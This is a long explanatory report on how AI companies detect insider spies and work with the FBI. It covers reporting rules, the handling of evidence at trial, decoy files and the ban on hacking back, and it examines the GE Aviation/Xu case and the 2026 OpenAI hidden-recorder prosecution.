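- **InfraGard.** This FBI partnership is open to individuals who help protect critical infrastructure, and has no revenue requirement.
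- **The Internet Crime Complaint Center.** It takes reports of hacking. Barnes & Thornburg advise filing a complaint there and then giving its number to the field office.

OpenAI and Anthropic now earn enough to join DSAC. A startup with fifty employees and a valuable model does not, but it can still get to know its local coordinator. The FBI encouraged companies to build such relationships in a cyber-defence campaign it began on November 30, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*.

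Most of the newer offers of help concern hacking. If a foreign service has recruited an engineer, a counterintelligence squad handles the case, and many of those squads are reportedly short of staff. The squad may also find no crime to investigate yet. FBI officials told GAO that these collectors may not break any law until they transfer information to a foreign entity. A company that refers a case early may therefore hear nothing for months, and it has no right to a progress report.

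#### Leaving the suspect in place

The hardest decision is whether to cut off the suspect's access. Doing so at once stops the theft but warns him, and the FBI may never learn who was paying him. If the company leaves his access in place, agents can watch him meet his handler, but he may steal more.

The company decides whether to restrict a suspect's access immediately or wait, because the FBI can ask it to wait but ordinarily cannot order it to. The suspect's access should matter more than the strength of the evidence. If an engineer could copy the model weights in an afternoon, the company should remove that ability the same day. It can wait if the engineer is passing on meeting notes, because each week of delay does less damage.

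The company may also have to consider people outside it. If Twitter had left Ali Alzabarah in place, for example, he could have kept looking up dissidents.

A company can limit the damage more quietly by reducing the suspect's access gradually, as OpenAI did in 2026, or by moving him to a less sensitive project. Whatever the company chooses, its lawyer should record the reasons, since customers or investors may later ask why it let a suspected thief keep working.

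#### Dismissal, search and arrest

If agents plan to search the suspect's home, the company can have security staff take his laptop and badge at the office during the search, so he has no chance to destroy what is at home. A judge must already have signed the warrant. Google could not do this in the Ding case because it had questioned him and collected his laptop before it referred the case to the FBI.

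An arrest may come long after a search. Agents arrested Ding two months after theirs because they first had to examine what they had seized. The local US attorney's office usually prosecutes, but a charge of economic espionage, which involves a foreign government, needs approval from the Justice Department's National Security Division. Trade-secret theft is easier to prove, so prosecutors often charge both.

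The company becomes a witness. Its engineers explain what the files contain, and its security staff explain the logs. A company that lost its secrets is usually also a crime victim under federal law, with a right to speak at sentencing and seek restitution. It can't withdraw the charges or stop prosecutors from accepting a plea deal it dislikes.

### Whether a company has to report

No general federal law requires a private company to report a crime it discovers. Misprision, the federal offence of concealing a felony, requires an active step to conceal it, and silence alone does not ordinarily count.

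In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of misprision, which means concealing a felony, and of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission. Hackers had taken data on 57 million people in 2016, when Uber was already answering the commission's questions about its security. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken nothing. He received three years' probation. An AI company that paid a departing spy to sign a false statement would also risk prosecution.

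Several narrower rules may still apply to an AI company.

| Rule | What a company must report | Would it cover a suspected spy on the staff? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days | Rarely, because theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury |
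| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state, within 72 hours | Probably rarely, because the final version largely follows California's |
| A 2023 SEC rule for listed companies | Material cybersecurity incidents, to investors, within four business days of deciding that they are material | Only if he used the company's systems and the loss matters to investors |
| Federal rules for companies with a facility clearance | Actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their sites, to the FBI in writing | Yes |
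| The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause | Cyber incidents affecting protected defence information, to the Pentagon, within 72 hours | Only if he reached that information |

The facility-clearance rule is the only one in the table that requires a company to report directly to the FBI. Read literally, it covers all of a cleared company's sites, even those that do only commercial work. A laboratory cleared for one Pentagon contract might therefore have to report a suspected spy in its chatbot team, although its lawyers could argue for a narrower reading.

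The SEC rule matters more as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. It covers unauthorised events on or through a company's information systems, so it would probably cover an engineer who uploaded training code but not one who described the code in conversation. The attorney general can delay a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and the FBI handles companies' requests for a delay. A listed company that wants to keep an investigation secret therefore has good reason to call the FBI before it decides that the loss is material.

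A listed company must not mislead investors about a theft, even if it has no specific duty to disclose it. In 2024 Unisys, a technology company, paid the SEC $4 million to settle charges that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already taken its data. A laboratory that has already caught a spy similarly risks misleading investors if it tells them only that spies "could" target its staff.

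The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, counts the theft of model weights as a serious incident and generally allows five days for a first report. An American company might therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft that no American law required it to report to the FBI.

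### Why companies hold back

Publicity is the most obvious deterrent to going to the FBI. Customers learn from an indictment that the company lost its secrets, and they learn how if the case goes to trial. Google's security staff had to explain in court why their software had missed Ding's uploads. Researchers who share the suspect's nationality may also wonder whether the company now suspects them.

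Companies also fear losing control, because agents may ask for more records than the company wanted to hand over and come across an unrelated problem, such as a privacy violation. The FBI tried to reduce this fear in the cyber strategy it published on September 9, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, the bureau promised to "pursue the actor, not the victim" and to collect evidence about the crime by the least intrusive feasible method. The promise should reassure hacked companies, but it appears in a document about cybercrime and does not prevent regulators from acting on what the investigation reveals.

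Steptoe, a law firm that advises companies on these cases, is more favourable to early contact. It says that companies that approach law enforcement get help in real time and show that they are cooperating. It also recommends deciding in advance when to bring in lawyers or the FBI, which is sensible because few people make good decisions just after discovering a theft.

#### Keeping secrets out of the courtroom

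The third fear is that the trial will disclose the secrets the company wanted to protect. This could happen because a defendant has a right to see the evidence against him and to be tried in public, but federal law reduces the risk in several ways.

Section 1835 of the federal criminal code requires judges in trade-secret cases to protect confidentiality as far as the defendant's rights allow. Before a judge allows disclosure of anything the owner calls a trade secret, the owner may explain in a sealed filing why it should stay confidential. Prosecutors may appeal a disclosure order immediately. A company does not lose its legal rights in a secret by giving it to the government for the case.

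Judges also issue protective orders, which may require defence lawyers and their experts to read the files on a secured computer, promise to use them only for the case, and return or destroy their copies afterwards. Witnesses can describe a document in general terms while jurors read the details. Closing the courtroom is much harder, because the Constitution guarantees a public trial.

Prosecutors can avoid much of the problem by charging an attempt or a conspiracy instead of a completed theft. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the defendants had allegedly tried to buy the process for making a cancer drug from an undercover FBI agent. A federal appeals court held that the government did not have to prove the documents held real trade secrets, because the defendants could be guilty of attempting to steal what they believed to be secrets. They therefore had no right to see the unredacted documents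 just to challenge that point. A case built this way may never require an AI company to show anyone its training code.

A separate law, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, governs classified evidence. It lets a judge replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still defend himself about as well. If the judge finds that no summary is adequate, the government may have to drop a charge to protect its source. The act does not cover a company's own secrets, which are ordinarily unclassified.

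### When a company becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies only to the government and those who act for it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a parcel that a forklift had damaged. They found plastic bags of white powder inside a tube, put them back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again without a warrant and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine.

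The Supreme Court upheld the search. The employees had opened the parcel on their own initiative, so the Fourth Amendment did not apply to what they did. The agent could look again at what they had already seen, because he learned nothing new by doing so. The test went further, but it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and the court held that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in that fact.

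An AI company can therefore search its own systems without a warrant and give the results to the FBI, as long as it obeyed the ordinary laws on monitoring. The limits matter more for material that belongs to the suspect, such as his personal chatbot account. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four images attached to a customer's email, but no Google employee had opened them. The federal appeals court that covers California held that an investigator needed a warrant to open them. If an AI company's software flags a private conversation that no employee has read, the FBI should probably get a warrant before reading it.

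A company can become the government's agent if it searches because the FBI asked it to. Courts in California consider whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or to serve its own purposes. A company that investigates a theft of its own code is clearly serving its own purposes, but this is less clear if it begins reading an engineer's messages because FBI agents want to know whom he meets.

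A company's consent can sometimes make such a search lawful. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), two employees of a payments company entered a colleague's locked office at night and copied his hard drive for the FBI. The same appeals court treated them as acting for the government but upheld the search because the employer could consent to a search of its own computer. The employer's consent would not have covered his home or personal phone.

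#### Interviews under threat of dismissal

An employer's power to dismiss anyone who refuses an interview becomes a problem when the government is behind the interview. This happened to Gavin Black, a Deutsche Bank trader, and a federal judge considered his complaint in *United States v. Connolly* (2019). The government had "outsourced" an investigation into LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, to the bank and its lawyers (Massey, Walker and colleagues, *U.S. v. Connolly*, 2019). The judge found that this violated Black's right against self-incrimination.

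Black's case is an example of what to avoid. The bank's lawyers interviewed Black at least three times while his job depended on his cooperation, and the judge found that the first interview took place at the government's "behest", according to Lowenstein Sandler. Prosecutors then built their case on the bank's work.

It is unclear how far other courts will follow the decision. WilmerHale's *Connolly Ruling Creates Complications for Prosecutors, Companies Seeking to Cooperate* (2019) notes that the passage on company interviews may be non-binding, since prosecutors had not used Black's statements at trial and he lost his motion anyway. In 2022 an appeals court overturned Black's conviction for lack of evidence that the bank's rate submissions were false, so it did not have to rule on the company interviews.

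A company that wants its interviews to survive such a challenge can do a few things:

- decide whom to interview, and write down its own reasons, before it asks the FBI anything;
- refuse lists of questions from agents;
- hand over records that it collected for its own purposes, and let the government use a warrant or subpoena for the rest;
- leave agents to conduct any interview that they want for themselves.

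The company and the FBI can still talk. An agent who asks the company to postpone an interview has not directed it to question anyone, and the company can tell the agent when it plans to act. The risk begins when the FBI chooses the questions and the company threatens to dismiss employees who don't answer them.

### Decoys and the ban on hacking back

Besides dealing with the suspect, a company can set traps on its own systems. Its security team might create a folder that appears to hold the training plan for an unreleased model. Nobody needs the folder for their work, so the team has reason to question anyone who opens it. The team can also make each copy of the plan slightly different, for example by putting a different invented figure in each. If one of those figures turns up in a competitor's document, the company knows which copy leaked.

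A decoy should cause fewer false alarms than software that looks for unusual behaviour, because ordinary work does not lead to it. It will still catch curious people, and AI agents that search whole directories for an engineer who has never heard of the decoy. It will also miss an employee recruited as a spy who passes on only what he knows from his own job. The decoy's subject also matters, because a fake list of colleagues' salaries would attract employees who want to discuss their pay, and labour law protects those discussions.

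Planting a decoy file is not entrapment, because that defence applies only when the government induces someone to commit a crime. The decoy is legally riskier if it contains a beacon, hidden code that reports the internet address of whoever opens the file. A beacon raises few legal problems on the company's own network, but its legality is less clear on a thief's computer. Code that copies or deletes the thief's files would almost certainly be illegal.

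The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 bars unauthorised access to other people's computers and has no exception for victims. Lawfare notes that "hacking back" can mean either entering an attacker's systems or changing one's own network to make an attack harder, but the act treats the two very differently. A laboratory that sees its stolen model weights arrive on a rented server in Singapore may not log in and delete them, but it may sue, call the FBI or ask the hosting company to block the server.

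A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls Congress's long failure to revisit this rule the country's most consequential cyber policy choice. But there is good reason for caution, since attackers often work through innocent people's computers. Stener reports in *Delegating Hacking Back* that Congress has twice declined to loosen the ban over concerns about misidentified attackers, foreign policy and immunity. The rejected bill would also have expressly protected beacons, which suggests that its supporters did not think existing law clearly allowed them.

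#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals would let the president license private hackers, much as governments once licensed private ships to attack an enemy's trade. A 2025 House bill targeted foreign criminal networks and even state-supported groups, according to heise online's *Cyber pirates*. In July 2026, Representative Tim Burchett and Senator Mike Lee introduced another bill. It would let "digital privateers" raid cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries, according to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026). Those adversaries could include a foreign intelligence service. Neither bill appears to have become law.

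On August 12, 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, that lets vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Officials at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing and may also demand a bond of at least $1 million. The officials had 60 days to write the operating procedures, but it is unclear whether they met that deadline.

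The programme excludes any group that is an institutional part of a foreign government, such as China's Ministry of State Security, or that operates wholly under a foreign government's direction. A private hacking firm that sometimes works for the ministry might qualify, because officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

An AI company could also contribute without hacking anyone. Participating companies may sign commercial agreements to receive threat information from other businesses and use it to propose operations. A laboratory could report a criminal group that had broken into its network, but the programme does not help it against a recruiter who cultivates an engineer in person.

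The ban still applies to every company acting on its own, and even approved companies face legal risk. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that the 1986 act exempts authorised law-enforcement activity, but that courts may not extend this exemption to a private firm. It also warns that an American contract gives no protection under the laws of the country where the target's computer is located.

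### How GE Aviation and the FBI caught Yanjun Xu

The best-known example of a company and the FBI working together began with the GE Aviation engineer whose talk in Nanjing was paid for by Yanjun Xu, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security. Flying's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage* reports that, since December 2013, Xu had been inviting aviation experts to China to give university lectures.

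The FBI learned of the engineer's trip and approached the company. In November 2017 agents questioned him at GE's offices, and he agreed to help them. Under the bureau's direction, he kept writing to Xu. GE helped choose material that would look valuable without giving much away, including a doctored list of the files on his work laptop.

When the engineer mentioned a business trip to Europe, Xu arranged to meet him in Belgium, where he hoped to copy the files on the engineer's laptop. Belgian police arrested Xu on April 1, 2018, and Belgium extradited him to the United States that October.

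Accounts differ on who drew Xu there. VOA reports that he went to meet an employee who had been working with the FBI, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Spy Gets 20 Years for Aviation Espionage Plot* says an agent posing as the employee lured him. Both could be partly right if agents wrote some of the messages sent under the employee's name.

| Task | GE Aviation and its engineer | The government |
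|---|---|---|
| Spotting the approach | The engineer knew about the paid trip | The FBI learned of it and came to GE |
| Winning his cooperation | GE let agents question him at its offices | Only prosecutors could decide whether to charge him |
| Keeping Xu interested | The engineer wrote to him, and GE helped choose what to send | The FBI directed the operation |
| Arresting Xu | Nothing | Prosecutors charged him in secret, Belgian police arrested him and Belgium handed him over |
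| Proving who he was | GE staff explained the technology | Agents searched his phones and online accounts |

GE could have dismissed the engineer when it learned of the trip, but Xu would probably have turned to someone else. Instead, GE contributed a credible employee to the FBI's case, along with documents that could fool an intelligence officer who knew the industry. The engineer had good reason to fear prosecution, and GE could not promise that he would avoid it, though prosecutors never charged him.

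In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. A year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

The Xu case would probably be hard for an AI company to repeat. The government spotted it, the engineer cooperated, and Xu was willing to travel to a country that would extradite him. A recruiter who does everything by video call from Nanjing gives the FBI no chance to have him arrested abroad, and Xu's colleagues have presumably learned from his mistake.

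The United States sent Xu back to China in November 2024, before he had finished his sentence, in an exchange that freed three Americans.

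## The OpenAI recording-device case of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's own staff found a hidden recorder in a conference room, linked it to an employee and took the case to the FBI, whereas at GE Aviation the FBI knew about the suspicious trip before the company did. Prosecutors in the OpenAI case charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. Senior officials have described the case as a foreign threat to American AI, but he is not charged with espionage, trade-secret theft or acting for Saudi Arabia.

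### Nine days from discovery to arrest

Alfozan joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. He earned $385,000 a year plus a $2.2 million equity grant, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A company watching for engineers with money troubles would have had no obvious reason to investigate him.

On September 30, 2026, a specialist team searched an executive conference room in San Francisco for surveillance equipment, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The team found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of the television. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that someone had installed the recorder around September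 28. It is unclear whether the search was routine or whether something prompted it.

OpenAI's ordinary telemetry would probably have missed the recorder. Prosecutors say Alfozan had modified it so that no data could pass between it and the television, which left the television nothing to log. Wi-Fi monitoring might have detected the recorder if it was transmitting, but not if it only saved sound to a memory card.

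The recorder was a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a small circuit board from a Chinese manufacturer, according to The National (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reports that it sells for $24 on Amazon. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", which describes its setup more accurately than its hardware. Its memory card was encrypted, and OpenAI said the device could also transfer data discreetly.

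#### How OpenAI identified a suspect

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it. The models examined copies of the data stored on the device and tracked changes to it. They had no recordings to examine because OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card. The company's public statement does not explain how the analysis led to one person, so outsiders can't tell how much the models added to the evidence from cameras and other records. OpenAI sells these models, which gives it a reason to credit them.

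The cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to use it and only executives and their assistants could book it. The Associated Press first reported half a dozen such occasions in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. A later version, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), gives nearly a dozen in September alone.

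No camera filmed the installation, because the room itself had none in September. OpenAI added one after finding the recorder. According to the complaint, the new camera filmed Alfozan entering the room on October 5 and checking behind the television. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) says the footage shows him planting the device, but OpenAI had found it before that footage was taken. The footage suggests he knew where to look, which is strong evidence against him, but it does not show who put the recorder there.

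Later that day, security staff found a bag that Alfozan had left unattended elsewhere in the building. It held his wallet, his identification and a second recorder, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

#### The arrest and dismissal

OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI sometime between September 30 and October 9. It cut off Alfozan's access to its systems and offices in stages, put him on leave and took back its equipment. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had agreed on the timing with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

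The room camera shows why waiting can help. If OpenAI had confronted Alfozan on September 30, its only evidence would have been a recorder with no readable files and footage of a man in a corridor. Waiting was also fairly safe in this case, because the company had already found the device and could keep confidential meetings out of that room.

The choice of charge probably helped the FBI move quickly. The interception law covers attempts, so agents did not have to recover a recording or show whom it was for. They had little time, because Alfozan and his family had one-way tickets to Riyadh for October 12. The United States and Saudi Arabia have no extradition treaty, so if the team had searched the room two weeks later, he would probably have been beyond the reach of an American court.

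### What the company found and what the government found

The evidence divides fairly neatly between what an employer can collect by itself and what took federal agents to obtain.

| Evidence | Who obtained it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder and its encrypted memory card | OpenAI, by searching the room | Who installed it, and what it had recorded |
| Footage of Alfozan near the room in September and inside it on October 5 | OpenAI, from its cameras | The installation itself |
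| His questions to an internal tool about rooms, calendars and meetings | OpenAI, from its own records | Why he asked |
| A second recorder in his bag | OpenAI's security staff | Whether he had used it at work |
| Electronic parts similar to the recorder's | Federal agents, who searched his home and phone | Whether he built the device from them |
| Photographs of another recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms | Federal agents, from his phone | Whether he placed any more |
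| WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family | Federal agents, apparently from his phone | Whether anyone asked him to record meetings |
| 540 recordings, and trade-secret material | Federal investigators, from his devices | When he made the recordings, and why he had the material |
| Questions to a chatbot on his wife's account | Unclear | Who typed them |

Some of OpenAI's most suggestive records came from its internal tool. Alfozan allegedly asked it about building addresses, meeting room sizes, and where the company's leaders and outside partners met. Prosecutors also cite questions about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. They say he also opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

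Before September 30, these questions would have looked ordinary. Engineers have to find meeting rooms, and a Saudi engineer might well be curious about his employer's dealings with his own country. An alert for everyone who asked where executives meet would mostly have flagged assistants and event staff. The questions became useful once OpenAI had a device and a date to work from, because it could then check who had asked about rooms like that one.

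Federal agents could look at what Alfozan did away from work. OpenAI would probably not have seen the parts or the photographs on its own. The photographs suggested to prosecutors that he meant to bug other rooms, and OpenAI said it had evidence of the same plan. Prosecutors also cited notes suggesting that he intended to collect the devices before leaving the company.

#### The chatbot account

In the days before the alleged installation, someone used an AI chatbot account belonging to Alfozan's wife to ask how to build a recorder. According to prosecutors, the questions covered how to record continuously, start recording when someone speaks, listen live through a browser and encrypt the memory card. Some were about the same model of device that OpenAI later found. Prosecutors attribute the questions to Alfozan and have not accused his wife of anything.

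The published accounts of the complaint and the later detention memo do not name the chatbot or explain how investigators obtained these questions. The complaint says the wife's account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's own, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Such an identifier might be a device or an internet address, which normally appears in the provider's records and not in the conversation. This suggests that the provider was the source, but does not show whether it volunteered the records or a warrant required them.

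OpenAI could have found the questions by searching its own customers' data if the chatbot was ChatGPT, but it could not have searched an account with another company. It is unsettled whether federal law on stored communications would have limited what OpenAI could hand over from a ChatGPT account. Employees whose families use their employer's chatbot at home have reason to want to know which chatbot it was.

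### The recordings

Prosecutor Nick Parker told the court on November 24 that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, according to Hindustan Times, which cites The New York Times. Dozens of them allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI.

If that is right, the search on September 30 came late. The recorder was behind the television for about two days, hardly long enough to capture dozens of meetings in one room. Some of the recording probably happened earlier, perhaps during September, when the cameras repeatedly showed Alfozan nearby. OpenAI owned that footage, but apparently nobody had a reason to review it until someone found the recorder.

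The figure could also mean less than it seems. Most of the 540 recordings evidently had nothing to do with OpenAI's meetings, and Alfozan may have attended some of the meetings he recorded. Recording meetings he attended would ordinarily be legal under federal law, but probably not under California law. His lawyers will presumably want to know which meetings the recordings cover and whether he attended them.

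Parker also said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. An engineer's work laptop normally contains such material, so the finding would be weak evidence of theft unless the computer was his own or he was not authorized to have the files. Even then, theft of a trade secret requires an intent to benefit someone other than its owner, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that intent.

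On October 13, OpenAI said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover spoken conversations, so the recordings don't contradict it. According to the complaint, people often discussed unpublished research in the room, and prosecutors say executives met government officials there around the time the device was allegedly installed.

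### Why the judge refused bail and then granted it

On October 18 prosecutors filed a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail until his trial. They argued that he had money, at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia and a foreign government willing to help him. His wife and three-month-old son had flown out the day after his arrest, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. Prosecutors also cited Ali Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer who left for Saudi Arabia before he could be charged.

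According to AP, his lawyer at the time, William Pernik, said Alfozan had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation so that they could spend about two months of parental leave in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview on November 6. He was willing to put up about $1 million, almost everything he owned.

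The date of the tickets shows that he was not fleeing the discovery of the recorder. It is less useful for judging whether he had planned to make recordings and then leave, since prosecutors claim he meant to take the devices with him.

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered in writing to cover Alfozan's bail and promised not to issue him travel documents. The offer seems to have hurt him. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the Saudi government would repay Alfozan if he fled and lost his bond, and on October 19 Tse refused bail. "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back," Tse said, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

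That worry had a precedent. The Saudi consulate had helped pay the bail of Abdulrahman Noorah, a Saudi student accused of killing a teenager with his car in Oregon in 2016. He removed his ankle monitor shortly before his trial in 2017 and turned up in Saudi Arabia.

#### The change in November

A new lawyer, David Rizk, asked for Alfozan's release again in November. His motion quoted prosecutors' admission that they had "found no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. That wording could leave room for old evidence, but Hindustan Times describes a broader concession, that prosecutors knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. Prosecutors replied that the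 defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete.

Tse changed his mind on November 24 and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Alfozan had to pay $500,000, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear a GPS monitor, keep a curfew and stay in northern California.

The size of the bond cannot explain the change, since Alfozan had offered about as much in October. Saudi Arabia could also repay his friends as easily as it could repay him. Tse's remark suggests that he had come to see the case as less serious. A defendant who faces at most five years for secret recording has less reason to flee the country than one who expects an espionage charge.

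The next day, prosecutors moved to revoke the release. They argued that nothing relevant had changed since October and that Alfozan was as "disincentivized" as before to stay for his trial. The court scheduled a hearing for 1 p.m. on December 3. There appears to be no public account of the outcome yet, and no further charge is known.

### Was Saudi Arabia behind it?

Prosecutors have never claimed to know why Alfozan wanted recordings. In an October memo, they wrote that he might have hoped to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also warned that "additional serious charges" could follow.

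Their best evidence of a foreign connection is the WhatsApp correspondence. Throughout 2025 and 2026, as late as October 5, Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family whom the filings do not name. This person repeatedly urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative, and wrote in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", meaning he agreed, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). He said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

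Such messages could come from a foreign intelligence service or from anyone recruiting for a Saudi AI company. In the messages that have been reported, no one asks for recordings or company secrets. The royal was also urging Alfozan to leave OpenAI, an odd request to make of a useful source inside the company, unless the aim was to hire him and gain whatever he had learned.

Alfozan had said on an Arabic-language podcast that he wanted to build expertise in America before returning to Saudi Arabia, as he said Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had advised him to do in 2016. He also described a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area that advised companies back home. Anyone at OpenAI who understood Arabic could have listened, but many foreign engineers hope to go home one day, and saying so is not evidence of spying.

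The help he received after his arrest is also hard to interpret. His family's tickets were bought by a military official, which suggests good connections, and the consulate's offer shows that the kingdom cared about his case. But governments often help citizens in trouble abroad, and neither act shows that anyone in Riyadh knew about a recorder in September.

When the Justice Department announced the charge, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats". Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case an alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal OpenAI's communications, and described the theft of such technology as a serious threat to national security. But six weeks later, the department's prosecutors could not identify a theft or a foreign employer.

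By then federal agents had searched Alfozan's home and phone, read his private messages and gone through his recordings, none of which OpenAI could have done on its own. They still could not compel a member of the royal family to answer questions in Riyadh, and a grand jury subpoena is of little use for getting records from a Saudi bank. Intelligence agencies might know more than prosecutors are willing to use in court, as they did in the Twitter case, but no one has said so publicly. Alfozan is entitled to be judged on the evidence the government produces.

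His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay. The trial may not establish whom he was recording for, because a jury can convict him of illegal recording without deciding that question.

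## What remains out of a company's reach, and proposals to close the gap

OpenAI found the hidden recorder and federal agents searched the suspect's phone, but nobody has shown who, if anyone, wanted the recordings. A company can catch many leaks and thefts alone, but it has little chance of identifying a trained foreign intelligence officer who uses a false identity.

### The gap for five kinds of insider

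| Insider | What a company could detect alone | What it would need from a government |
|---|---|---|
| A careless leaker | Secrets posted in the wrong channel, pasted into an outside service or shown on a conference slide | Word of what foreign services are asking about |
| A self-interested thief | Large copies, unusual access, an undeclared business | Warrants for his home and private accounts, and an arrest |
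| An employee recruited by a state | Access beyond his job, usually late | His payments, his private messages and his handler's identity |
| An employee coerced through family abroad | Very little, unless he tells someone | Intelligence on who is making the threats, and refuge for relatives who can leave |
| An officer under a false identity | A crude forgery, or a new hire who is not the person interviewed | Foreign birth and travel records, or a source inside the service that sent him |

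Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, asked 20 experts how outsiders might obtain an AI company's techniques. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery and planted staff but also employees who say too much at a conference without knowing that they are helping anyone. No monitoring system will record a conversation in a bar, but training employees and telling fewer people about each project both help. A company needs little from the government to do either.

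Stealing files leaves traces. Google's logs contained the evidence against Linwei Ding long before anyone looked at it. Government help matters mostly after the theft is discovered, when someone has to search a house or stop a suspect from boarding a plane. A company can close much of the gap for both leakers and thieves with its own money and attention.

An employee recruited by a state can limit himself to information he can already access for his job, so the best evidence is often in bank records and private messages that only the government can obtain.

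Coercion may leave even less for a company to detect. Suppose an intelligence officer visits an engineer's parents in Shanghai and mentions their son's job. The engineer has no unexplained income and no grudge against his employer, and he has a strong reason to keep quiet. An April 2026 letter from two senators to nine AI companies, published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, cited a 2025 report that found people with relatives or money in mainland China particularly vulnerable to such pressure. The FBI can't protect the engineer's parents there, although it can arrest someone who threatens him in California.

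The company could promise that anyone who reports a threat will move to less sensitive work without losing pay or status. This would cost little and would probably reveal more coercion than any software.

False identities range from simple to elaborate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the employer's computers running at an American address. An employer that meets its recruits in person should catch many of these operatives.

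It would probably not have caught Sergey Cherkasov. According to Dutch intelligence, he was a Russian military intelligence officer who had spent years building a life as a Brazilian called Viktor Muller Ferreira. He earned a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University and won an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Dutch authorities turned him away when he arrived in 2022. His degree was real, and neither the university nor the court could easily have discovered that his Brazilian identity rested on false papers.

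### RAND's five security levels

A company can also limit what any insider can take, whoever they work for. The best-known guide is RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights that drew on interviews with 32 experts. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the attack each should stop. The report is more than two years old, but people in the field still use its terms.

| Level | Attack it should stop | What it asks for or says about insiders |
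|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Basic security training |
| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Leaves insiders out, although they are among the biggest remaining risks |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources | An insider-threat programme, and fewer people with access to the weights |
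| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors |
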